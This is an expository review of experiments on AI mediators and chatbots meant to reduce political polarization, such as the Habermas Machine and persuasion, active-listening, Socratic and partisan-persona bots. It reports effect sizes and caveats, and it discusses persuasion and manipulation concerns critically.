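In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for groups instead of pairs. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It imitates caucus mediation, in which a mediator hears from each person privately before proposing something to all of them.

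Most groups had five members, all living in the United Kingdom. They took about 15 minutes over each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements for the group. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A smaller model, called a reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
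4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election, and kept the winner. It repeated the process to give the group several statements.
5. Members rated and ranked these statements, and the one that came top became the group's initial statement.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of it. The system used the critiques, along with the original opinions, to produce revised statements in the same way.
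7. Members ranked the revisions, then chose between the best revision and the initial statement.

The election in step 4 is simulated, using predictions of how people would vote instead of actual votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed strongly.

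The critiques helped as well. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques and then compare revisions that used them with revisions that ignored them. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their critiques.

### Human mediators and changes of opinion

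To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for statements the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Neither the mediators nor the machine had a critique round. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

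The researchers also measured how divided each group was by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of the question from the percentage on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about 8 points on average after mediation. One person changing sides in a group of five usually adds 40 points, so the average rise is modest, equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion. Participants reported no change in their own view after 60 percent of discussions.

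In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not increase. In an exploratory analysis, views converged by a similar amount in discussions where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests the benefit comes from private mediation itself, whether the mediator is a person or an AI. The machine's main advantage would then be speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes.

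Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organizes such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60 to 75 percent and support for making asylum easier went from 39 to 51 percent, but opinions on Brexit didn't change.

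When opinion shifts in the same direction in many separate groups, an obvious possible cause is bias in the mediator. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far the mediator's statements leaned towards one side and how far opinion moved that way. This counts against a large bias, though the check could easily have missed a small one.

### Agreement without warmth

None of these results measures how people feel about the other party's supporters. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a similar criticism in *Computation and Deliberation* on BLOG@CACM. Sætra points out that the experiment left out respect, trust and empathy between participants, so it can't distinguish real understanding from wording that everyone can accept.

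In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues largely accept the point. Participants never dealt with each other directly, which may have made them more candid but gave them little chance to build trust or empathy. Encouragingly, participants surveyed in the follow-up often felt that they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But these answers describe the experience of taking part, and participants could have given them while still disliking people on the other side.

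Agreement on policy and warmth toward the other party can change separately. In Huddy and Yair's experiment, compromise between party leaders did not reduce affective polarization. But in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), affective polarization fell while people's own positions did not change. Five people who agree on a paragraph about the minimum wage may think no better of the other party's voters, and may even think worse of them if they see the paragraph as a concession forced on the group.

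*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites work by Fishkin and colleagues in which deliberation lowered affective polarization, with lasting effects. Personal contact may explain this change in feelings. The Habermas Machine removes direct contact, whereas a rephrasing assistant preserves it and makes it more pleasant. The assistant therefore seems more likely to reduce partisan dislike, even though the Habermas Machine has stronger evidence on agreement.

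AI can also moderate a live discussion without writing anything for the participants. The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues describes a 2023 test on Stanford's platform for deliberative polls. Participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one on statements such as "opposing arguments were considered". These ratings again measure the quality of the conversation, not warmth toward the other side.

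### Whether mediation smooths over minority views

A system that looks for statements most people will endorse could leave out what the minority cares about, and the voting rule alone offers little protection against this. Suppose three members of a group rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and statement B at 7, while the other two rate A at 1 and B at 6. In a ranked election, A wins by three votes to two, although two people strongly dislike it. B would win on average rating, 6.6 to 5.8.

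So a choice that looks technical can decide whose view prevails. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may trust the mediator because they misunderstand design choices like this one and think the mediator is more objective than it is.

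Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions counted towards the statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of divided groups on average. Their opinions received 29 percent of the weight in the initial statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, so the critique round gave dissenters more than their proportional share. Opinion still tended to move towards the majority, with the majority side growing in about 30 percent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 percent.

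This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply write down the majority's position. But it only shows which way a statement leaned, and a statement can leave out a minority's particular reasons even when the overall balance is right. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold their concern into a general heading such as "community impact", or drop it. Enríquez and colleagues also cite research from 2025 in which summaries by language models systematically underrepresented minority views.

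Group size probably explains much of the difference between these findings. In a group of five, a lone dissenter makes up 20 percent and can complain if the statement ignores her. Among 10,000 people, nobody can check the summary against everything the others wrote. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 follow-up that large groups might get short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that people can inspect, though they say this still needs testing. They also warn that the reward model may misinterpret non-standard English, which would distort the writers' predicted votes before they are counted.

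A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record disagreement, for example by stating what members accept and where they still differ. That answer works only if training rewards such statements. The system learned from how strongly people endorsed its statements, and people may well prefer a pleasant sentence about shared values to an accurate account of their disagreement.

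### Volunteers, the public and real decisions

People who sign up for paid online studies may be more patient with strangers, or with software, than the public is. The best evidence against this comes from the citizens' assembly, whose 200 members endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the other participants did, and whose agreement rose in the same way. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* used a nationally diverse sample from a survey firm, but everyone in it had agreed to take part in a study, and more than half had chats that ended early.

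Matching a sample to the population on age and region doesn't make people equally willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a mediator could work well for everyone who takes part and still miss many of the most distrustful people. A rephrasing tool has a similar problem, because the angriest users have the least reason to turn it on. In Huq and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the people offered relational suggestions never used one.

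Participants in these experiments also had nothing to gain from the outcome. When a statement can influence a law, people have a reason to exaggerate their opinions to shift the result in their favour. The Habermas Machine is designed on the assumption that participants are sincere, and its creators list strategic behaviour and real political stakes among the open questions.

Governments have begun to use related tools. According to Weinberg, the state programme Engaged California used AI to organize public comments on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. These tools summarize what people tell a government, and Weinberg defends them on grounds of scale and inclusion, not their effect on feelings between partisans. Enríquez and colleagues are enthusiastic about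 the field, but they conclude only that its components can work in carefully designed settings, not that they already work reliably in practice.

Independent experiments are under way. In one, described in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, about 400 Finnish university students deliberated in spring 2026 about the use of AI in higher education. The experiment separately varies whether AI helps students learn about the topic and whether it helps combine their viewpoints, so it should show which kind of help matters. The planned outcomes include knowledge, attitudes and trust.

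Other developers want to reduce human involvement further. *Habermolt* (2026) objects that people using a mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and has AI representatives deliberate for them instead. That would save a great deal of time, but in the gun conversations, the benefit came from one person feeling understood by another. Two AI representatives could reach an agreement without giving either person that experience.

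## Chatbots that argue against the user or press the user to reason

A chatbot can also argue the opposing side itself, so nobody has to find a willing opponent. But the user never meets anyone who holds the opposing view, and any warmth towards such people has to carry over from a conversation with software. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this happens in two experiments with 1,035 American adults.

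### Three ways to disagree

Participants marked their positions on 11-point scales for four issues: gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and American involvement in the war in Ukraine. They then wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme. For most of them, those sentences became the first message in a live chat with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which argued back. Everyone knew it was an AI and had to send six messages before continuing with the survey.

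The chatbot's manner came from its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which users usually don't see. Hruschka and Appel wrote three versions that argued against the participant:

- The unreceptive bot stated its counterarguments flatly, without the hedges and acknowledgements that signal conversational receptiveness.
- The receptive bot used those signals and avoided negating what the participant had written.
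- The active-listening bot did the same and also ended every message by drawing the participant out, mainly with a question.

If someone objects to background checks for gun buyers, the unreceptive bot might reply, "That is wrong. Checks don't stop lawful owners." The receptive one might write, "I understand the worry about lawful owners, though checks may affect them less than it seems." The active-listening bot could add, "What concerns you most about them?" Active listening between people also includes nods and encouraging murmurs, which text can't convey, so the bot had to rely mostly on questions.

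A control group chatted with a bot about their experiences with firefighters. Any pleasant conversation might leave people feeling generous, and this comparison helps separate that effect from the political argument's.

The first experiment, in January 2025, had 508 Democrats and Republicans. The second, three weeks later, had 527 people chosen to match the adult population on age, gender and race. It left out the receptive bot that didn't practise active listening, to make the remaining groups larger.

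The study measured issue polarization as the distance between a participant's answer and the middle of the scale. To measure feelings, it asked participants to rate "a person who would disagree" with them on their chosen issue, using the thermometer and six traits such as selfish and intelligent. As in the gun-law chats, that person could belong to the participant's own party, so this measure is close to affective polarization but not identical.

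### Opinions softened either way, but feelings depended on manner

The table gives standardized effects (d). Positive numbers mean that the first group named ended up with less extreme opinions or warmer feelings.

| Comparison | Issue extremity | Thermometer | Trait ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive vs firefighters, experiment 1 | None detected | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Receptive vs unreceptive, experiment 1 | None detected | 0.55 | 0.33 |
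| Active listening vs firefighters, both experiments | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Active listening vs unreceptive, both experiments | About 0 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Unreceptive vs firefighters, both experiments | 0.28 | About −0.3, by subtraction | About 0, by subtraction |

Arguing with a bot made people's opinions less extreme than chatting about firefighters did, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Courtesy made no difference. This result comes from combining the experiments. In the first experiment alone, extremity did not detectably differ among the four groups.

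Feelings followed a different pattern. In the first experiment, people who had argued with the receptive bot rated their opponents almost exactly as warmly as people who had talked about firefighters (d = −0.01), but much more warmly than people who had argued with the unreceptive bot (d = 0.55). So the receptive bot didn't increase warmth on this measure, and the unreceptive bot seems to have reduced it. Hruschka and Appel likewise warn that unreceptive chatbots could fuel polarization.

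Two things weaken that inference. The firefighter chat may have raised people's ratings a little, which would make the blunt bot look worse than it was. The trait ratings also barely show the effect. In the combined data, active listening beat the firefighter chat and the blunt bot by the same amount on traits, so those two did not differ. The blunt bot seems to have made people feel colder towards their opponents without lowering their opinion of their opponents' character.

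The active-listening bot did improve on the firefighter chat, by 0.23 on the thermometer and 0.31 on traits. Hruschka and Appel's coefficients for the second experiment imply that the active-listening bot's users ended roughly 6 degrees warmer than the blunt bot's users and 3 or 4 degrees warmer than the firefighter group. Both differences are larger than the two degrees from a week of reordered posts on X, but the survey came right after the chat, with no later follow-up.

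Some of the goodwill extended to other people. Users of the active-listening bot were more willing than the blunt bot's users to talk in future to a person who disagreed with them (d = 0.29). They also wrote more receptively during the chat, as people do with a courteous human partner. But when participants in the second experiment replied to another person's opinion on a different topic, the groups wrote equally receptively, so the chat apparently didn't make receptive writing a habit.

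### A bot with a destination

Hruschka and Appel's bots argued against people without trying to move them to a particular opinion. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had a chatbot try to move people to the middle of a seven-point scale and excluded anyone already at the midpoint.

In the first trial, in December 2024, 811 Americans had up to six minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o to discuss aid to Ukraine. The persuading bot had a list of fact-checked arguments for moving people to the midpoint, keeping aid at its current level. The comparison bot, which Walter calls neutral, had a system prompt instructing it to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident in them. The trial therefore compares a bot that challenges people with one that agrees with them.

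About 33 percent of people who talked to the persuading bot moved towards the middle, compared with 9 percent of those who talked to the validating bot. Most people in both groups didn't move. The persuading bot brought opinions 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the validating bot did (d ≈ 0.42). The validating bot hardly changed anyone's position, so nearly all of that difference came from the persuasion.

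Walter surveyed participants again about 29 days later, under a different researcher's name and with a redesigned questionnaire so that they wouldn't connect it with the trial. About 70 percent took part, and the effect on opinion was still statistically significant. This is good evidence that a short chat can have a lasting effect on opinion. But the follow-up's main question was about Ukraine policy, so we can't tell from it whether feelings towards opponents lasted or changed later.

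Immediately after the chat, the groups didn't differ in how they felt about people with very different opinions, or in how far they thought such people shared their morals. Those who had talked to the persuading bot did report understanding opponents better. However, Walter compared only the answers given after the chat, and the persuading bot's group had started with slightly more understanding (70 versus 68 out of 100) and slightly colder feelings (51 versus 54). The higher starting score for understanding could have produced some of the apparent gain, and the colder starting feelings could have hidden a small gain in warmth.

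### People and plain text as competitors

Walter's second trial, in August 2025, had 838 participants and concerned immigration. One group chatted with the persuading bot, another chatted with a person from the opposite side who would earn a dollar for changing the participant's opinion, and a third read the list of arguments that the bot and the human persuaders had.

| Treatment | Movement towards the midpoint | Change in warmth towards opponents |
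|---|---|---|
| AI chat | 0.14 points | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Human chat | 0.10 points (not significant) | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Text | 0.24 points | +0.7 (not significant) |

Opinions changed most among people who read the text, although the three treatments didn't differ significantly. The study had no untreated group, so part of even these small changes may have happened anyway.

The AI did better than the human persuaders on feelings toward opponents, and the difference was statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that people who knew they were about to meet a human opponent rated such opponents at 57 before the chats, compared with 48 in the other two groups, so their ratings had further to fall. The AI was not detectably better than the text. It slightly increased people's belief that opponents shared their morals, by 2.9 points out of 100. Understanding of opponents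 fell after all three treatments, though not significantly after the AI chat, so the one gain in the first trial didn't recur.

Participants could also share a dollar with someone from the other side. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, whichever treatment they had received. The trial was too small to rule out modest differences, but nothing in it suggests that the chatbot made people more generous.

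A conversation tailored to the individual did no better than a printed list. People enjoyed the AI chat most and felt it addressed their concerns best, but neither predicted a change of opinion, whereas learning something new and trusting the source did. The AI used a median of five arguments, compared with three for the human persuaders, and opinions changed less in the AI chats that contained more arguments. Walter suspects the extra arguments added little and put people off. Another possible explanation is that the bot kept arguing with the people who resisted.

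A later experiment by several of the researchers behind the gun-law chats supports the same conclusion (Argyle et al., 2025). It tested four kinds of AI persuasion and found that neither interaction nor tailoring worked much better than a single generic message. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), one version asked reflective questions to help people persuade themselves, and opinions shifted by about 2.5 to 4 points on average. A good leaflet may be enough if the aim is only to moderate opinions. Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that conversation matters more for feelings, because a bot can reply courteously to what the person has just written. However, they didn't compare their bots with a courteous text.

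### Defending one's own side or the other

Debate teachers often have students defend a position they reject, on the theory that people are persuaded best by arguments they thought of themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with the AI and 58 wrote an essay alone. The topics included postal voting, trade unions and oil drilling.

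In half of the AI conditions, people defended their own view while the AI attacked it. In the other half, they played devil's advocate while the AI defended their actual view. People who argued for their own side showed a larger drop in affective polarization (d = 0.21) and a larger shift in opinion (d = 0.20), although the researchers had expected the devil's advocates to soften more. They measured affective polarization as the difference between how people rated those who agreed with them on the topic and those who disagreed.

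Participants who played devil's advocate had to invent arguments they disliked while the AI made an articulate case for the view they already held. About 17 percent of them never managed to argue the other side. People who defended their own view heard a competent case against it, similar to what Hruschka and Appel's participants heard. This suggests that the content of the AI's replies matters more than the effort of composing arguments for the other side. Those who defended their own view also did better than people who wrote an essay for their own side, though for feelings this difference narrowly missed significance (d = 0.33, p = 0.058).

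Only about 15 percent of the advantage in feelings was consistent with people changing their opinion on the topic. The rest must have another explanation, such as the AI's openness or a less stereotyped picture of the other side.

Tone made no detectable difference for people defending their own view. Their feelings improved about equally whether the AI debated to win or looked for common ground. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, by contrast, manner had a large effect. The results probably differ because Zhu and colleagues' debater was never very rude. It opened with phrases like "No offense, but..." and finished by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, which the instructions for Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive bot ruled out. For participants playing devil's advocate, the friendlier tone did help (d = 0.26).

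When participants returned two weeks later, the drop in affective polarization had disappeared. But the second session used new topics, so participants were rating a different set of opponents. Someone who has warmed to supporters of postal voting may not have warmed to supporters of diversity programmes. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the rebound as a sign that one session does little to reduce animosity in general, and don't claim that the effect on the original opponents had gone. A third of participants had dropped out by the second session, with women and Republicans more likely to leave.

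In one unfavorable result, people who defended their own view against the AI scored lower afterwards on support for democratic norms than those who wrote the equivalent essay (d = 0.35). Beforehand, 44 percent of all answers were already at the top of that scale, so scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that warmer feelings bring stronger support for democracy.

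### Asking for reasons instead of giving them

A Socratic chatbot asks users to state the reasons for their position and then examine those reasons, without making arguments of its own. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments of this kind with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a platform built for research on public discussion.

The first experiment concerned gun restrictions based on mental health. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing alone, an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, or an AI that corrected their grammar. The grammar checker is a clever control because people use an AI on their own political writing without having its content questioned.

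The second experiment compared the Socratic bot with the grammar checker on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate and were less inclined to endorse extreme comments. They also donated more across party lines, which makes this one of the few chatbot studies in which behaviour changed as well as survey answers. Walter found no such change in the dollar game. A donation is still an indirect measure of feeling, since people may give to a cause because they now partly agree with it.

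The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties had already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, easily swayed by political leaders or rarely in contact with the other party. Their arguments didn't get better, but they considered more alternative perspectives. A month later, the effects had lasted in only some cases, with little change on issues people hadn't discussed.

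The shift among people who seldom meet the other side is encouraging, because they are the ones a chatbot could help most. But the unsure moved more than the confident, which is less encouraging because confident partisans are probably more hostile. The approach is already in public use. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Washington, D.C., became the first American city to adopt deliberation.io, a platform that includes a Socratic module, in July 2025.

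### The middle is not always right

A less extreme opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. The midpoint of a survey scale depends on the question's wording and often on current policy. In Walter's first trial, a person who wanted to keep aid to Ukraine at its 2024 level counted as perfectly moderate. If Congress had then halved the aid, the same person would have wanted a large increase and counted as polarized, without having changed their mind.

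Walter defends the midpoint as a neutral reference point because no specific policy would win agreement, and notes that it was the most popular answer before the screening. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but a poor one for deciding what an assistant should tell people. The bot's instructions gave it the argument "We don't pay all that much" for people who wanted less aid, with aid put at about 0.35 percent of American output. For people who wanted more, the argument was "We pay a lot", with a total of $175 billion. Both figures had passed a fact-check, but each person got a selection designed to move them, and two friends who compared notes afterwards might reasonably feel that the bot had manipulated them.

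A chatbot can instead argue for whatever position the evidence supports. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Participants either discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it, or took part in one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief in the theories. Partial belief in such a theory would be a poor goal for a chatbot. Hruschka and Appel make a related point about values, saying they see no merit in depolarizing a debate in which one side's position is racist or sexist.

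The accuracy problem takes a different form for feelings, because a user can come to feel better about opponents without learning anything true about them. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the courteous and blunt bots all gave counterarguments, and the differences in warmth came from how the bots expressed them.

### Steering people is persuasion

The technique a bot uses to move people to the centre could also move them elsewhere, and Walter expects that partisans or foreign governments could use it to increase polarization. In the trial, the bot at least had instructions to make clear that it favoured the moderate position. But the prompt also said that participants "must like you after this interaction and want to keep talking to you", which resembles a sales technique more than civic education.

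In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose a test of legitimate influence that doesn't prescribe which views people should end up with. They compare the effect of an AI with that of a deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. An AI passes if it changes people's views roughly as such a poll would. On this view, a shift toward or away from the centre is acceptable when it comes from good information and discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which sets out the full argument, cautions against training models to match the polls. Kroner Dale and colleagues also want other tests alongside this one, because a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments.

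The test works best for opinions, because polls provide a comparison. It also doesn't show whether the user agreed to be influenced. Someone who opens a debating app has asked for an opponent, while someone who asks a general assistant what an immigration bill contains has not. A Socratic bot is easier to justify here because it works from the user's own reasons, and participants in *Beyond argumentation* felt as much in control with one as with the alternatives. But the choice of questions can also steer people, and they may be less likely to notice.

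### Whether anyone would stay

All these participants were paid, and several of the designs made it hard to leave early. Hruschka and Appel required participants to send six messages. Zhu and colleagues paid about $24 an hour for dialogues that typically lasted 16 minutes, yet fewer than a tenth of the eligible people on the recruitment site took part. They also discarded 27 percent of completed first sessions for poor quality. In ordinary use, people can close the window at the first counterargument, so these chatbots, like AI mediators, may fail to reach the most hostile people.

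Evidence is mixed on whether people would choose a chatbot that challenges them. In Walter's first trial, participants enjoyed and trusted the persuading bot less than the validating one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, which tested chatbots given a party identity, likewise found that the conversations that reduced polarization were less satisfying. However, Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries who said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. What people say they want from a chatbot may not predict which one they keep using.

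Users of the active-listening bot were far more willing to talk to it again than users of the blunt one (d = 1.35), although both bots disagreed with their users throughout the conversation. This difference was more than twice as large as any effect the bots had on opinions or warmth. A blunt chatbot would probably lose most of its users before it did them much harm, but one that disagrees politely and asks questions might keep enough of them to be useful.

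## Chatbots that speak as a supporter of the other party

Hruschka and Appel's bots expressed an opinion but did not identify with a party. In other studies, users talk to a chatbot that presents itself as a typical Republican or Democrat, and researchers then measure how the users feel about real supporters of that party.

The idea comes from contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. According to the theory, meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against that group, especially if both sides have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of an authority.

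### When real opponents talk

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In the first experiment, 478 people spent about 12 minutes discussing their idea of a perfect day. They were split into two groups that differed only in whether people knew that their partner supported the other party. Those who knew ended up 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters than those who didn't (d = 0.34), although the setting met perhaps one of Allport's four conditions.

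The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics: what people liked about their own party and what they disliked about the other. Talking about a perfect day warmed feelings again, but neither political conversation had a detectable effect. People who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to. Santoro and Broockman conclude that dwelling on disagreement undermines the benefit of contact. They acknowledge that their prompts were about the parties, not issues, so the focus on party identity may have been the problem.

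Other experiments have found that political opponents can warm to each other even when they talk about politics. Rossiter and Carlson (2022), in *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, had Democrats and Republicans discuss the 2020 election just after Joe Biden's inauguration. Although this was a very tense time, people who had an eight-minute text chat ended up 6.2 degrees warmer towards the other side than people who wrote about the election on their own. In a later study by Rossiter, described in the University of Notre Dame's *Is depolarization possible*, chats between opponents reduced affective polarization whether or not they were about politics. Stecula and Levendusky also found that cross-party political discussion reduced it.

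Political conversations between opponents often reduce hostility, but many people avoid them. *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025), a field experiment in Brazil, found that the most hostile partisans were the ones who stayed away from them.

### Whether people would rather face a bot

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans for *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. The first measured how much unpleasantness people would accept to avoid talking with a supporter of the other party. Its 608 participants chose repeatedly between having such a conversation, about immigration, for three minutes and writing about their own death for some number of minutes. The survey adjusted that number until the two options seemed equally bad. Participants then had to do the option they had picked last, which gave them a reason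 to answer honestly.

Half the participants had a live person as their opponent, and the other half had an AI representing a typical member of the other party. On average, three minutes with the person seemed as bad to participants as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with the AI seemed as bad as 5.06 minutes.

On average, an AI partner halved the aversion, as Lira Luttges and colleagues say. But the median was 3.38 minutes for a human partner and 3.00 for an AI, so the typical participant was only slightly more reluctant to face a human. The averages differ mainly because some people would do a lot to avoid a human partner, and a bot may be most useful for reaching those people.

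Their dread may be misplaced, because none of the human conversations contained a personal insult. However, the people who dreaded those conversations most had presumably chosen the other task.

### How a bot can be too extreme and still correct a belief

In the second study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans spent ten minutes chatting with a bot to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy. The bot ran on GPT-4o, with a short system prompt that gave it a party but no positions. Before and after the chat, participants estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much a typical member of the other party would agree with six statements, such as "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet". Participants also rated their own agreement, and the researchers put the same statements to the bots.

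| Party | Members' own average | The other party's guess before the chat | The bot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. But the Republican bot's position was only about 0.6 points too low, while Democrats' guesses about Republicans had been about 1.6 points too low. A typical Democrat who adopted the bot's position as her new guess would therefore cut her error by more than half. The average error among Democrats actually fell from 1.68 points to 1.05.

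The same reasoning works less well for Republicans, whose average guess about Democrats was already closer to the truth than the Democratic bot was. Their errors still shrank, from 0.70 points to 0.54. Individual Republicans had guessed too high or too low, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average, so the bot could help many of them. Another weakness is that the "real" Republicans and Democrats used as the benchmark were the study's own participants, recruited through a survey website.

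Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 degrees, with gains of 5.1 among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. About half of the participants became warmer, and most of the others didn't change. Warmth towards their own party fell by only about 1 degree, so most of the change in the affective gap came from reduced hostility towards the other party. But the study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice or from demand effects.

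### Control groups and a costly choice

The third study dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 679 Democrats to ten minutes with a Republican bot, with a bot that debated whether cats or dogs are better, or with the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, compared with 17.0 after the pet debate and 17.1 after the game (d = 0.58 and 0.59). An irritating control conversation probably doesn't explain the result. The pet bot was told to look for points of argument, which might have soured its users' mood, but their ratings were almost identical to those of the game players.

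The 12-degree difference is much larger than the 5 degrees Democrats gained in the previous study, although the bot had the same instructions. One possible reason is that participants in the third study didn't give a rating beforehand, and people who have just given one may stay close to it. That can't be the whole explanation, since participants in a later study did give a rating beforehand and the difference was still nearly 10 degrees.

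The fourth study tested whether people would act differently. After a five-minute chat, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real opponent or writing about their own death. Again, they had to do what they chose. Among those who had discussed immigration with an outparty bot, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had debated pets. The odds of choosing it were 1.33 times as high in the immigration group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.71, so the true effect could be very small.

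This comparison is also harder to interpret than the one in the third study. By then, the researchers had rewritten the outparty bot's instructions so that it would be warm and curious, make fun of itself, acknowledge reasonable points on the other side and admit where its own side was wrong. The pet bot was still told to argue, and this time there was no video game group. Some of the six percentage points may therefore reflect how much more pleasant the outparty bot was to talk to. Even so, a choice with consequences is stronger evidence than another thermometer rating.

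### Separating the bot's party from its opinions

People usually expect supporters of the other party to disagree with them. If a Democrat warms to Republicans after talking to a Republican bot, it is hard to know whether the bot's party or its opinions changed her feelings. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, by Kim, Seckin and colleagues, varied the bot's party and its opinions separately.

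In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans each chose an issue that mattered to them and described their position. GPT-4.1 then replied as a supporter of their own party or of the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them, which made four groups (a 2×2 design). The bot stated its party and its stance in its first message. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a bot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them. Each conversation lasted at most four exchanges.

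The table compares the other three groups with people whose bot supported their own party and agreed with them. All figures are in degrees on the feeling thermometer.

| Bot | Inparty warmth | Outparty warmth | Affective gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inparty, disagrees | −2.28 | +0.86 (not significant) | −3.12 |
| Outparty, agrees | −1.03 | +4.27 | −5.29 |
| Outparty, disagrees | −0.74 (not significant) | +2.28 | −3.02 |

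The bot that spoke as a supporter of the other party and agreed with people reduced the gap between their feelings towards the two parties most, mainly by making them warmer towards the other party. The bot that spoke as a supporter of their own party and disagreed with them reduced the gap mainly by making them cooler towards their own side. This second change counts as depolarization on the usual measure, but it left people about as hostile to the other party as before.

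The effect of the disagreeing outparty bot is harder to assess. Only 63 percent of its users recognized that it mostly disagreed with them, probably because it was so polite. Among users who recognized this, the gain in outparty warmth shrank to 0.7 degrees and was no longer significant. Kim and colleagues therefore suspect that the bot's civility produced the original effect. But dropping the people who misread the bot breaks the random assignment, because those who noticed the disagreement may have been warier of the other party to begin with.

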